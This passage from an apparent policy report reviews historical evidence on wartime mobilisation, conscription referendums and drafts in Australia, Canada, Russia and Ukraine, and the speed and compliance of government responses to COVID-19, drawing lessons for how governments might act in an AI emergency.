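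The statistics are weaker than the headline fractions suggest. The result for output comes from only twenty cases, and pre-war income is no longer statistically significant once distance from the fighting is included, because the richest countries were mostly the farthest away. The result for spending comes from fourteen cases, one of which is the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Harrison gives that case its own variable, which guarantees a perfect fit for it. Without that variable, the share of variation explained falls from 82% to 43%, and the effect of income is no longer statistically significant.

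It is also hard to separate the effects of wealth and democracy, because most of the rich countries were democracies. The draft paper *Correlates of Mobilization in the Two World Wars* (Eloranta and Harrison, 2006) tried to do so by including a score for pre-war democracy. Other things being equal, more democratic countries had weaker output growth in the First World War and stronger growth in the Second. Across both wars, they spent a somewhat smaller share of GDP on the military than their wealth and other characteristics would predict. The draft nevertheless concludes that democratic institutions helped rich countries raise money for war. Its coefficients and conclusion are weak evidence because the combined sample has only nine countries.

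If democracy helped make these countries rich, controlling for income hides part of its effect. But that advantage would have taken generations to build, and it wouldn't make a democratic government quicker in a crisis than an equally rich dictatorship.

### Whether democracies win more wars

The political scientist David Lake found that democracies had won about four fifths of their wars since 1816. He argued that democracies have stronger economies and more willing citizens because their governments find it harder to enrich themselves at the public's expense, and that other democracies tend to come to their aid.

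Dan Reiter and Allan Stam made the best-known case that democracies are more likely to win wars. According to PoliSciData, their 1998 article covered all wars between states from 1816 to 1982 and found that this was true both when democracies attacked and when they were attacked. In their 2002 book *Democracies at War*, they report that democracies won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. Among countries that were attacked, democracies won 63% of the time and dictatorships 34%.

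Reiter and Stam thought that democracies fight better and also choose their wars more carefully, since a leader who loses a war is likely to lose the next election. Careful choice would explain a good part of the 93%, but it wouldn't help in an AI emergency, which a government can't decline to enter. The figures for countries under attack are therefore the relevant ones. Choice affects these figures too, because attackers pick their targets, but they presumably prefer countries they expect to beat, whatever their form of government.

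Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, objected that many of these wars were not fair tests. He excluded wars in which one side was far stronger or had far more at stake, and wars in which democracies fought alongside dictatorships. A data set can record the Second World War, for example, as a victory for Britain and the United States, although the Soviet Union faced nearly all of Germany's military effort until 1943. After reviewing the major wars since 1815, Desch concluded that a country's form of government has little effect on whether it wins.

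In 2009 Alexander Downes reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data, which left out wars that ended in a draw and classed every country as an attacker or a target, even if it joined later. When he included draws and treated late joiners as a separate group, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also pointed to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 partly for domestic political reasons, without being confident of victory.

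An advantage that depends on such choices can't be large or reliable. Wealth may explain some of the advantage that remains. Reiter and Stam reported that democracies at war did not have larger economies than their opponents, but Hungarian Conservative's essay *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* objects that their study compared countries year by year, not the two sides in each war. In both world wars, the side with most of the rich democracies had a much larger combined economy.

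### When there is no time to mobilise

All these advantages took time to use. Harrison points out that economic strength would have mattered little if the aggressors' plans for a quick victory had worked, and against some countries they did. France was a rich democracy with about five million men under arms in 1939, but Germany defeated it in 1940 before France could use its own resources or those of its allies. The sea helped Britain survive long enough to mobilise, and distance did the same for the Soviet Union.

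War economies took years to build, while an AI emergency may last days. A government facing one would be closer to France in May 1940 than to the United States in 1943, and would have to rely on whatever it had already prepared. Britain's food plans are therefore a more useful precedent than its peak military share. Britain was a democracy and drew them up in peacetime, and most were ready on the day they were needed, though it had twenty years after the previous war to prepare them.

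## Conscription with and without public consent

A military draft tests public consent more directly than a war budget does, because conscripts must serve in person and may die. They can also refuse in ways that officials count, by claiming an exemption, ignoring the summons or leaving the country. Draft records therefore show who obeyed and who didn't, information that statistics on war economies don't provide.

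### Levi's theory of contingent consent

Margaret Levi developed her theory partly from records of military service in six democracies. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), she argues that people feel obliged to obey a government they judge trustworthy. Such a government keeps its promises, decides fairly by the standards of its place and time, and shows that it can and will punish free riders, who leave the burden to others.

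*A Weapon Against War* (Levi and DeTray, 1992) examines why a man who is called up might become a conscientious objector. He may doubt that the war is worth fighting, distrust the government's promises or fairness, or see other men refusing. Any of these can turn him against serving, but he'll refuse only if he can bear the consequences. Levi and DeTray call this "contingent dissent", to distinguish it from the pacifism of a Quaker who would refuse whatever the consequences and from the opportunism of someone who simply wants to stay at home.

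The theory predicts that people who think the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate will obey only under coercion. Those who think it trustworthy but not legitimate will obey if it also makes free riders obey, and those who think it both will obey without coercion or assurance about others. Consent can also unravel, because people who were willing to serve become less willing when they find that others are not serving, according to Levi (1997) in *The Contingencies of Consent*. In another chapter of the same book, *The Institution of Conscription*, Levi concludes that a democracy that wants to draft its citizens must therefore at least use a formula that the legislature has enacted and that treats people roughly equally.

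This theory is hard to test where people are punished for refusing to serve, because a low rate of refusal may reflect fear more than consent. In the First World War the US army inducted 20,873 men whom local boards had recognised as conscientious objectors, and about 80% soon gave up their objection. Some were verbally and physically abused in the training camps. During the Vietnam War the number of objectors exempted for every 100 men inducted rose from 5.6 in 1968 to 14.2 in 1970. Opposition to the war was growing, but draft boards were also becoming more lenient and the Supreme Court had widened the grounds for objection. Levi and DeTray conclude that both growing opposition and easier exemption mattered, but that their data can't show how much each contributed.

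The theory can also explain almost any refusal afterwards, since a researcher can usually find some complaint about the war, the government or the neighbours. Levi acknowledges that people sometimes refuse only out of laziness or self-interest, and she infers their motives from evidence such as sermons and newspaper editorials. The best test is to compare groups that face the same law and penalties but have different reasons to trust the government, and Canada provides such a comparison. Australia provides a different kind of evidence, because its government asked people directly whether they consented.

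### Australia asks its voters

Australia had required men to train for home defence since 1911 but sent only volunteers to fight overseas. By 1916 too few were enlisting. Britain wanted 5,500 reinforcements a month, and the Australian divisions suffered more than 28,000 casualties in France between mid-July and early September. The Labor prime minister, Billy Hughes, could not get overseas conscription through the Senate, where members of his own party opposed it, so he put the question to voters. According to the historian Tom Frame, Hughes hoped a popular mandate would lift him above the political division.

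Hughes announced the vote on 30 August 1916 and held it 59 days later, on 28 October. According to the National Archives of Australia's *Conscription referendums, 1916 and 1917* (2020), the question was whether the government should have, "in this grave emergency", the same power to compel service abroad as it already had at home. The proposal lost, with 1,087,557 votes (48.4%) in favour and 1,160,033 (51.6%) against. If about 36,000 of those who voted against had voted in favour, Hughes would have won.

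Hughes may have lost those votes through impatience. Three weeks before the poll, expecting to win, he ordered eligible men aged 21 to 35 to report for medical examination and enrolment. The army took their fingerprints because forged exemption certificates were being widely traded. Frame thinks the fingerprinting, and resentment at Hughes for presuming the result, worked decisively against him. Frame also writes that most serving soldiers voted no, but gives no support for this. Anzac Portal's *Conscription debate in Australia during World War I*, a government history, provides better evidence, reporting a counted majority of more than 13,000 in favour among the troops in France and the Middle East.

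Both campaigns argued about equal sacrifice. Supporters said that a fair system would not leave the dying to volunteers while other men stayed at home. Trade unions replied that employers were profiting from the war while inflation eroded wages, and that conscripting soldiers might lead to conscripting labour. Opponents also disputed the official estimate of how many men the army needed. Many Catholics of Irish descent distrusted Britain, whose war this was, especially after the Easter Rising in Dublin that April. Levi's theory predicts these doubts about the purpose, the government and whether other people were doing their share.

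Many Australians were still willing to fight in the war. Over the four years 416,809 enlisted, equal to 38.7% of the men aged 18 to 44. The Australian War Memorial's *Enlistment statistics, First World War* gives the numbers by year. The monthly averages here count 1914 from 10 August, when recruitment opened, and 1918 up to the armistice.

| Year | Enlistments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
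| 1914 | 52,561 | 11,200 |
| 1915 | 165,912 | 13,800 |
| 1916 | 124,352 | 10,400 |
| 1917 | 45,101 | 3,800 |
| 1918 | 28,883 | 2,800 |

Enlistment had been falling since the middle of 1915, so the vote alone does not explain the collapse after 1916. In June 1916 enlistment was at its lowest for more than a year, and it fell further in July and August. According to Honest History's *The 'Divided sunburnt country' series* (2016), it jumped in September and October, possibly because of the call-up and news from the Somme, then fell again and never recovered. The defeat left the government without a way to reverse the decline.

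Labor split within weeks. Hughes formed a new party, promised not to bring in conscription unless Germany looked like winning, and won the 1917 election. That December he held a second referendum. Britain wanted a sixth Australian division, which would have needed 7,000 men a month, nearly twice what volunteers were providing. Hughes proposed a narrower plan, under which volunteering would continue and any gap would be filled by a lottery among single men, widowers and divorcees aged 20 to 44 who had no dependants. Voters rejected it by 1,181,747 to 1,015,159, with 53.8% against.

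Within a year, Australians chose Hughes to govern them and refused him conscription, the power he most wanted. Asking for a smaller burden didn't help him. He had also just broken the spirit of an election promise, although he could argue that the war was going badly enough to justify it. On Levi's account, a broken promise is a reason to withhold consent even from a reasonable proposal. With this evidence, we can't separate the effect of the broken promise from that of another year of terrible casualties.

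### Canada compels

Canada's prime minister, Robert Borden, faced a similar shortage but responded differently. Parliament passed the Military Service Act in late August 1917, making male citizens aged 20 to 45 liable for service overseas. Borden then fought a general election on the issue in December and won decisively, though he lost heavily in the French-speaking parts of Quebec.

Borden had also changed who could vote. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War*, one new law gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters and took it from many recent immigrants from enemy countries, while another extended it to everyone in the armed forces. More than 90% of the military votes went to Borden's side. His winning margin was larger than the number of votes either law brought him, so he would probably have won anyway. But the changes gave people who already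 distrusted him a good reason to doubt that the election was fair.

French-speaking Canadians had older reasons for distrust. They believed that the federal government had broken promises about bilingual education, and that it could rightly conscript men only if an enemy invaded Canada. They also feared, with good cause, that they would be given orders in English, which some of them could not understand. Quebec had about 27% of Canada's population but supplied only 14.2% of the army's recruits, many of whom probably belonged to its English-speaking minority.

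French Canadians are a useful test of Levi's theory because a rival explanation, based on poverty, predicts that they would have volunteered. Poor and unemployed young men usually volunteer more readily than richer ones, even when the state has treated them badly. Levi (1997) points out in *Giving and Refusing Consent* that the Irish volunteered in large numbers for the nineteenth-century British army, as Black Americans did for Vietnam. French Canadians also had relatively low incomes, but they stayed at home. Distrust of a particular government's promises explains this better than poverty does, although it doesn't explain why the Irish and Black Americans volunteered despite many broken promises.

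The draft met resistance from the start. Tens of thousands of men refused to register. Of the 401,882 who did, 93% applied for exemption, so some 1,390 two-member local tribunals faced about 374,000 claims. In the registration district of Hull, Quebec, officials called up 3,458 men without exemptions, and 1,902 of them, or 55%, never reported and were never caught. That figure comes from the Communist Party of Canada (Marxist-Leninist)'s *Opposition to Conscription in Canada and Quebec*. The party has an interest in showing resistance, and the document calls Hull's rate the highest in the country, so the figure should not stand for Quebec as a whole.

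On 28 March 1918 federal officers in Quebec City arrested a young man who wasn't carrying his exemption certificate. A crowd attacked the officers and freed him, and the disturbance grew into several days of rioting over Easter. The government declared martial law and sent in more than 6,000 soldiers. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports up to 150 casualties, including four civilians whom soldiers shot dead.

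Resistance extended beyond Quebec. The 93% is a national figure, and the election had shown that most English-speaking voters supported conscription. Many of the men who asked a tribunal to excuse them must therefore have come from families that approved of the draft. Farmers were angry for a different reason. Borden had won their votes by promising limited exemptions, mostly for sons who worked on the land, and his government broke the promise after the election. Their anger later helped build new federal and provincial parties.

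Conscription did give Canada soldiers. By the armistice it had conscripted 99,651 men found fit to serve and sent 47,509 of them overseas. About 24,100 joined units in France, where they helped keep the Canadian Corps fighting through the costly battles of the last hundred days. The historian Jack Granatstein, quoted in Legion Magazine, considers them important to those battles despite their reluctance. More than 50,000 others were still in Canada and would have mattered if the war had lasted into 1919, as many expected.

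### What asking and compelling produced

Canada and Australia recruited almost the same share of their people during the First World War. New Zealand, which began conscripting men by monthly ballot in November 1916, recruited a far larger share. These shares come from *The Over-Expansion of the First AIF in 1916* (Reviews of Military Books, 2014), an article on the Australian Imperial Force.

| | Australia | Canada | New Zealand |
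|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Voters refused in October 1916 and December 1917 | Parliament passed a law in August 1917; government won an election in December | Parliament passed a law in August 1916 |
| First call-up of conscripts for overseas | None | January 1918 | November 1916 |
| Recruits as share of white male population | 13.4% | 13.5% | 19.4% |

The Canadian share includes men still in training, so it looks slightly better than the Australian one. Compulsion came too late in Canada to add many men. Conscripts who went overseas made up about a tenth of all the men Canada had sent or was training by November 1918. New Zealand had longer to use its law, and its defence minister also refused to create more units than the country could keep full. At the armistice its one division had 17,434 men, whereas the five Australian divisions had averaged 10,561 that July. Some of that gap reflects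 Australia's decision in early 1916 to expand from two divisions in the field to five. The article blames that decision on generals and an inattentive government more than on the voters.

Neither method was fast. Hughes needed 59 days to get the public's answer, which was no. Canada took about four months to go from passing a law to its first call-ups, then spent months dealing with exemptions, evasion and riots. A government that doesn't ask for consent may not save time, because people who haven't agreed can slow the order down. In the compliance model set out earlier, this delay results from weak felt obligation.

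The Australian procedure had the advantage of limiting the effect of government errors. The demand for reinforcements may well have been too high. A document kept with the *Diaries* of Charles Bean, Australia's official war historian, puts it at one stage at 16,000 men a month, more than any voluntary scheme could supply. The army gave up on the sixth division in September 1917, three months before the second vote, and the Allies won without it. The voters didn't know this would happen, but their refusal stopped the government from making a commitment it could not have sustained. The Canadian government, which could enforce its decision, tightened the rules in the spring of 1918 by withdrawing some of the exemptions.

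Hughes's defeat shows how a government can lose a mandate by asking for it during a crisis. A referendum can change public opinion as well as measure it. Hughes's referendum gave his opponents eight weeks to campaign, became partly a verdict on him and his divided cabinet, and drew in grievances about wages, profits and Ireland. After losing, he couldn't impose conscription by other means without openly defying the public, and the second defeat settled the matter for the rest of the war.

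Hughes had few alternatives to asking the voters. The Senate would have blocked conscription, so he lost a vote on a power he was unlikely to get anyway. Borden's parliament was willing to pass the law first, and he went to the voters afterward. A government that needed a new power over AI companies during an emergency would have Hughes's problem if it had to win over a divided legislature in public. If it lost, every company would know it could safely refuse. Passing the law before an emergency avoids that risk.

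### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Both of the 1917 governments were elected and were fighting far from home. Russia and Ukraine differ from each other in both respects, since Russia is an autocracy that invaded its neighbour and Ukraine is a democracy defending its own territory.

President Vladimir Putin ordered a "partial mobilisation" by decree on 21 September 2022, and his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, set a target of 300,000 reservists. On 28 October Shoigu reported that the army had met the target. That was three times as many men as Canada conscripted in 1918, though Russia drew on trained reservists and a far larger population.

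The order also led large numbers of people to leave Russia. Kazakhstan alone counted more than 200,000 Russians arriving in the first two weeks, though some travelled on or went home. At the time, 72% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, that they supported the actions of their armed forces in Ukraine, and almost half said they felt anxiety, fear or horror about the mobilisation. Polls in autocracies often overstate support, so the 72% may be too high, but people could support the war and still dread being sent to fight in it.

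In the rush, recruiters called up fathers of large families, men with chronic illnesses and men past the age limit. Putin acknowledged this on television eight days after the decree and told officials to send these men home. An autocracy can correct mistakes when they are visible enough to frighten its leader, though nobody could make Putin reconsider the war that had created the need for men. Over the next three years he didn't order another call-up on that scale. The army offered money instead, and in July 2024 Putin doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, on top of what regions paid. Almost no institution could have blocked another call-up, but he had decided that paying volunteers was safer than conscripting more men.

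Ukraine is a harder test of the idea that consent makes people obey, because its cause had overwhelming support. In May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 82% of Ukrainians opposed giving up any territory for peace. On the first day of the invasion the government declared a general mobilisation and barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. Volunteers came forward, and within about ten days the defence ministry reported 100,000 recruits to the territorial defence forces. In those first weeks, public consent helped Ukraine raise forces faster than a decree could have.

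The early willingness to serve did not last. As the war went on, the army needed men who had not volunteered, and they had reasons to hold back. Soldiers had no fixed date for going home. Corruption let some men buy their way out, and in August 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed every regional head of military recruitment over it. On Levi's account, both problems should weaken consent, since an open-ended demand is not a fair formula and a man who sees others paying bribes has less reason to go himself.

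The government knew it needed to change the rules but was slow to do so. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25, but Zelensky did not sign the bill until April 2024. A wider conscription reform reached parliament in December 2023, received more than four thousand amendments and came into force only in May 2024. Lawmakers had planned to let soldiers leave after 36 months of service, but dropped the provision at the request of the army's commanders, who could not spare them. The reform therefore made the obligation to serve stricter without the concession that might have made it seem fairer.

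Some of this delay came from parliament. But Zelensky also left the age bill unsigned for ten months, although nobody was blocking his signature and martial law had suspended elections. An elected leader who depends on public consent can hesitate even where he has the legal power to act, and that hesitation would be easy to miss in a study that only counted veto points.

The results were mixed. By mid-July 2024 about 4.7 million men had updated their details with the military authorities, as the new law required. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about two million men were on wanted lists for avoiding the draft and that some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. The two million figure overstates deliberate evasion because it includes men who had only failed to keep their records in order, but it is still large for a country whose people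 had been so united about the war.

Fear probably explains much of the evasion, and unfair terms made it easier for people to act on that fear. Casualties mounted over those years, so obeying became more dangerous, and that alone would produce more evasion. But the danger doesn't explain why so many men volunteered in the first weeks, when Western intelligence agencies expected Ukraine's defences to collapse and the risk must have seemed at least as great.

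People can support a cause and still refuse a particular burden, as Hughes's voters did when they enlisted in huge numbers but rejected conscription. Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, makes the same distinction for Americans who had confidence in their government in general but protested against the Vietnam War. In an AI emergency, most people might agree that the government must stop a dangerous system and still evade an order that cut off their internet access for a month, particularly if banks and ministries stayed connected. A poll showing support for strong action would not predict this. A published rule on who loses access, for how long and with what compensation would give people something definite to accept or reject. Ukraine's soldiers were still asking for a similar limit, a definite term of service, after four years of war.

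## How fast governments acted against COVID-19 in early 2020

In early 2020, governments had to decide within weeks whether to close schools, shut businesses and keep people at home. Fewer than five countries had reported a case of COVID-19 by 15 January, but about a hundred had by 11 March, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Because the same disease reached almost every kind of government within two months, researchers could compare how quickly democracies and autocracies decided to act, which is a separate question from whether people then obeyed.

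Nearly every government closed at least some schools in early 2020, and countries differed mainly in how long they took to do so. Cronert (2022), in *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, followed 170 countries from 28 January 2020 and found that by 7 April only Nicaragua had not closed schools anywhere.

### Measuring speed

Most of these studies use the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a daily record of each government's measures. The tracker grades each type of restriction by severity. For public events, 0 means no measure, 1 a recommendation to cancel and 2 a requirement. Its stringency index converts nine such grades to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them. A government that closed every school and did nothing else would score about 11. One that only recommended closing schools and workplaces and cancelling public events would score about 13. The index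 is useful for tracking a government's overall response, but a higher score does not always mean a tougher decision.

To study timing, researchers use event-history analysis, which estimates how soon an event happens. Cronert used a common version called the Cox model. It is built on the hazard, which here is the chance that a government closes schools on a given day if it has not already done so:

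h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard on day t, x is a country's democracy score, and e^β is the hazard ratio, the factor by which each extra point of democracy multiplies the hazard. Cronert estimated a ratio of about 1.35 on a ten-point scale. If a government had a constant 10% chance of closing schools each day, it would wait ten days on average. A government one point more democratic would have a 13.5% chance and would wait a little over seven days. The hazard actually rose steeply in March, so Cronert needed simulations to convert the ratios into waiting times in days. The hazard model can include countries like Nicaragua that had not acted when the study ended, which a simple average of waiting times would have to leave out.

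### Slower, faster or no different

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, found that democracies were slower than autocracies to close schools and workplaces, ban public meetings and impose lockdowns, and that the most solid democracies were particularly slow. They think governments find it difficult to encroach on well-entrenched rights. But they also found that many democracies took the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death was severe enough, and they couldn't explain why democracies differed so much from one another. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, studied 173 countries up to October 2021 and also found that democracies introduced lockdown measures more slowly and made them milder.

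Cronert found the opposite for school closures. Hallerberg and Wehner (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, found the same as Cronert for lockdowns in 188 countries. They also found that it made little difference whether leaders were scientists, women or populists.

Other researchers found no difference. In the most exhaustive test, researchers timed eight kinds of restriction in 186 countries and estimated 3,696 models, which also covered economic support. They tried three ways of classifying governments, two starting dates and several sets of control variables. More authoritarian governments were not consistently faster or slower to act. They were also no slower to lift restrictions, although many countries still had theirs in place when the data ended in June 2021. *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19* also reports that political rights and civil liberties cannot explain when countries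 locked down.

*COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviewed the first two years of research and described the findings on how quickly governments acted as mixed. The review includes studies by Lins and colleagues and by Sebhatu and colleagues, which the table lists with three others. V-Dem produces several of the democracy scores, as well as the *Democracy Report* by Nord and colleagues.

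| Study | Countries | Outcome | Measure of democracy | Result for democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronert | 170 | When schools closed | V-Dem electoral democracy score | Faster |
| Hallerberg and Wehner | 188 | When lockdowns began | Democracy or autocracy | Faster |
| Lins and colleagues | 168 | Time from first case to strict social isolation | V-Dem, democracy or autocracy | No major difference |
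| Sebhatu and colleagues | OECD members | Day of adopting each policy | V-Dem electoral democracy score | Slower where democracy was stronger |
| Redlin | 173 | Strictness and speed of lockdown measures | Democratic regime | Slower and milder |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers start the clock. Cronert describes four countries that show how much this matters:

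| Country | Democracy | Administrative capacity | School closure | Time since first case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Free elections | Low | Announced 11 March | No case yet |
| Egypt | Low | Low | Mid-March | 30 days |
| United Kingdom | High | High | Announced 18 March | 47 days |
| Singapore | Low | Very high | Began 7 April | 75 days |

Britain announced school closures only a few days after Egypt, but took 17 days longer when counting from each country's first case. Counting from the first case also makes latecomers look quick, because a country that the virus reached in late March could copy what others had already done. And it gives no sensible waiting time for El Salvador. Cronert therefore counted from 28 January for every country, but compared only countries that had recorded their first case on the same day. The models leave out China, the best-known example of a fast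 autocracy, along with Hong Kong and Mongolia, because all three had closed schools on 27 January.

*Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis* (Chiplunkar and Das, 2020) compares policies in 125 countries before and after each country's first COVID-19 case. Before the first case, containment policies in democracies were 33% less strict than in other countries. Within a week after it, the gap had closed, and democracies had moved ahead on testing, contact tracing and public information. The early gap was small in absolute terms. A week before the first case, the average containment score was only 7 out of 100, and a third of that is two or three points. Closing all schools would add much more to a government's score.

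*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) measures government responses starting at each country's tenth confirmed case. At that point, a country one standard deviation more democratic had a response about 20% less strict than the average, and its measures covered fewer areas of life. Speed appeared to matter less than strictness and breadth. Differences in testing complicate this comparison, because a country that tests widely will find its tenth case earlier in its outbreak, when it may have less reason to impose strict measures.

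Researchers also disagree about what counts as a democracy. Chiplunkar and Das used the Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10, and counted every country above zero as a democracy. That included Ethiopia, where the ruling party had won 512 of 547 seats in parliament. Their results held when they dropped all the countries with scores near the middle. A study of 152 countries found no significant effect of democracy on speed, but it used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which includes how well a government functions as well as how people elect it. Cronert found that democracy and administrative capacity had opposite effects on timing, so an index that combines them could easily show no effect. Sebhatu and colleagues compared only OECD members, so their study provides little evidence about autocracies.

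Results also depend on which measures researchers count. In Cronert's data, more democratic countries were generally quicker to close schools and workplaces and to restrict movement, but not to order people to stay at home. Democracies may hesitate more over an order that confines everyone. Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt (2022), in *The value conflict between freedom and security*, found no substantial difference in average strictness between 20 democracies and 20 autocracies from February to June 2020, but a five-month average can hide a week's delay.

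The 152-country study's measure of speed could mislead because it divides each government's stringency score by that government's own eventual maximum. Suppose two countries both reach a score of 40 on 1 March, and one stops there while the other goes on to 80 in April. The first counts as faster because it reached 100% of its maximum by 1 March and the second only 50%, even though their restrictions were equally strict that day.

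Finally, measuring a government's delay from its cases works only if the government reports them. In late April 2020, Turkmenistan was holding mass sporting events and still reported no infections. Cronert had to leave it out, along with North Korea and Tajikistan, because there were no case data. To allow for less extreme concealment, Cronert assumed that the least democratic and least capable countries reported cases a week late and missed half of them, and the results barely changed.

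### Free media and the response to deaths

Besley and Dray (2022), in *The Political Economy of Lockdown*, studied whether governments respond more to bad news when journalists are free to report it. They argue that citizens learn from free media how serious an outbreak is, which makes them more willing to comply with a lockdown and affects whether a government chooses one. They collected daily data on deaths, lockdowns and people's movements from December 2019 to 1 May 2020, and counted a country's media as free if the country scored above the median on a V-Dem index of free expression.

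Using the deaths that governments reported, Besley and Dray found that a doubling of deaths raised the likelihood of a lockdown by 15.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between countries with free media and those with censored media. But a government that censors its press may also hide deaths, so they simulated each country's outbreak from its population, age structure, hospital capacity and estimates of when the virus arrived and how fast it spread. They used the simulated deaths to correct for errors in the reported ones. After this correction, a doubling of deaths raised the likelihood of a lockdown by 23 points in countries with free media and by only 3 in countries with censored media.

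That gap is large but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so it only suggests that censorship made governments less responsive. There is stronger evidence that citizens cut their movements in response to deaths only where the media were free. Besley and Dray found no similar gap when they divided countries by income, education or general level of democracy, which suggests that information mattered more than other features of democratic countries. They did find some differences related to elections.

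Chiplunkar and Das found that democracies with freer media were slower to tighten containment at first, but tested more and did more to inform the public. Journalists can report the cost of closing businesses as well as the number of deaths, and both kinds of news are likely to influence a government that faces elections.

### Three weeks in Wuhan

In Wuhan, the government started slowly but then decided quickly. On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at a Wuhan hospital, passed on a laboratory report that suggested a SARS-like virus. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, warned a group of former classmates online. The next day the city announced 27 cases of pneumonia and said it had no clear evidence that the disease spread between people.

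On 1 January police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the disease. On 3 January they made Li sign a statement accepting that his warning was false and illegal, and the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. For almost two weeks officials registered no new cases, while the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was severe. The public did not learn this until 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, a respected lung specialist, said on state television that the disease was passing from person to person.

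The government then acted fast. Around 2 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan announced that it would shut its transport links at 10 that morning, cutting off a city of 11 million people. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said that about five million people had already left, many of them for the Lunar New Year holiday.

Chinese officials warned the public three weeks after doctors raised the alarm, and locked down Wuhan three days later. Doctors needed part of those three weeks to identify the new virus and establish how it spread, but officials also withheld what they already knew for at least the six days after 14 January. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. China's centralised system allowed a few leaders to close a city overnight, but it also allowed the mayor's superiors to stop him from warning residents.

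Taiwan, which has an elected government and fairly centralised decision-making, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, after its officials had seen the doctors' messages online. In China, Li died of the disease on 7 February, and the police did not withdraw the reprimand and apologise to his family until 19 March.

Democracies were also slow to detect the virus, for different reasons. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. On 25 February researchers running a flu study in Seattle tested their samples without approval and soon found a local case. Officials told them to stop. The rules were meant to ensure that tests were reliable, much like the safeguards that slow the federal agencies Pahlka describes. But nobody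 punished the researchers for telling their story, and the *New York Times* published it on 10 March, two weeks after they started testing.

### How many days democracy cost

Cronert's estimates of the time to school closure are the clearest figures in days. Each row of this table compares a country at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th. For democracy, that is roughly the difference between Turkey and Chile, and for administrative capacity, between Egypt and Italy.

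| Change | Effect on school closure |
|---|---|
| More democracy, all countries | 8–11 days sooner |
| More democracy, where capacity is low | 12–16 days sooner |
| More democracy, where capacity is high | 5–7 days sooner |
| More capacity, all countries | About 8 days later |
| More capacity, where democracy is low | 4–6 days later |
| More capacity, where democracy is high | 13–14 days later |

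On these figures, democracy sped up government action by about a week, even where the state was capable. Cronert attributes this to competitive elections, which made leaders fear that voters would blame them for deaths. A country with real electoral competition, such as Spain, would close its schools 4–7 days sooner than a closed autocracy like Iran. An autocracy such as Belarus, where many people vote but the elections are not competitive, would take about as long as Iran or slightly longer. If Cronert is right, democratic governments acted quickly because they could lose office, rather than because the public trusted them.

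Trust had a less consistent effect. Chiplunkar and Das found that among democracies, governments with more public trust responded more strongly, but the difference took about a month to develop fully. The 152-country study found that governments in individualistic societies were slower than those in collectivist ones, and that the gap was wider where people trusted their government. One possible reason is that trusted governments are more likely to respect their citizens' wishes, including the wish to be left alone.

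Cronert's estimates are correlations, and some autocracies, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain, closed schools quickly. The studies that found democracies slower leave the size of the delay uncertain. Cheibub and colleagues emphasise how much democracies varied, and Chiplunkar and Das found that any lag in containment had disappeared within a week of the first case. Other research found a much larger difference. Governments that had recently used violence against civilians or abused human rights imposed lockdowns and curfews about 48 days earlier in the pandemic than less repressive governments. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the timing of school closures, nearly all of which took place within ten weeks, and it compares governments by their record of repression rather than by how they were chosen. The researchers argue that abusive governments welcomed restrictions that also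 limited dissent, so part of their speed may have had little to do with the virus.

Veto points don't explain much of the variation either. Cronert tested three measures of political constraint, including the power of regional governments, and none had a significant effect on when schools closed. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font, 2021) even found that federal countries responded faster than unitary ones. Confidence in the health system and fear of economic damage did more than veto points to delay governments.

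Britain fits this pattern. Its government had scientific advisers, early testing and control of parliament, but on 12 March Boris Johnson said he would not close schools because the scientific advice was that it could do more harm than good. No legislature or court was holding up the decision. Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings later told members of parliament that he had been frightened of urging a change of course. He recalled thinking "What if I'm wrong?", because everyone was telling him that the alternative would cause a far worse outbreak in the winter.

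However, school closures are an easy test for a government with many veto points. Cronert chose them partly because most governments can cancel classes without changing a law, and routinely do so in bad weather. Few governments have a similar routine for ordering an AI company to switch off a model. A minister who first has to find the legal authority to do this could lose the week that competitive elections seem to have saved in 2020.

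## Trust and compliance during COVID-19

In 2020, governments needed millions of people to follow restrictions for months, and the police could check only a few. In the compliance model set out earlier, felt obligation matters most under these conditions. If the model is right and trust adds to that obligation, countries whose people trusted their government should have had fewer infections than equally well-prepared countries whose people did not.

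### What predicted infections

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries. They estimated how many people in each country caught the virus between 1 January 2020 and 30 September 2021, correcting for infections and deaths that official counts missed. They also estimated the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. After adjusting both figures for conditions that governments can't easily change in a crisis, such as altitude, national income and the age of the population, they tested 28 other factors, one at a time, for links to each.

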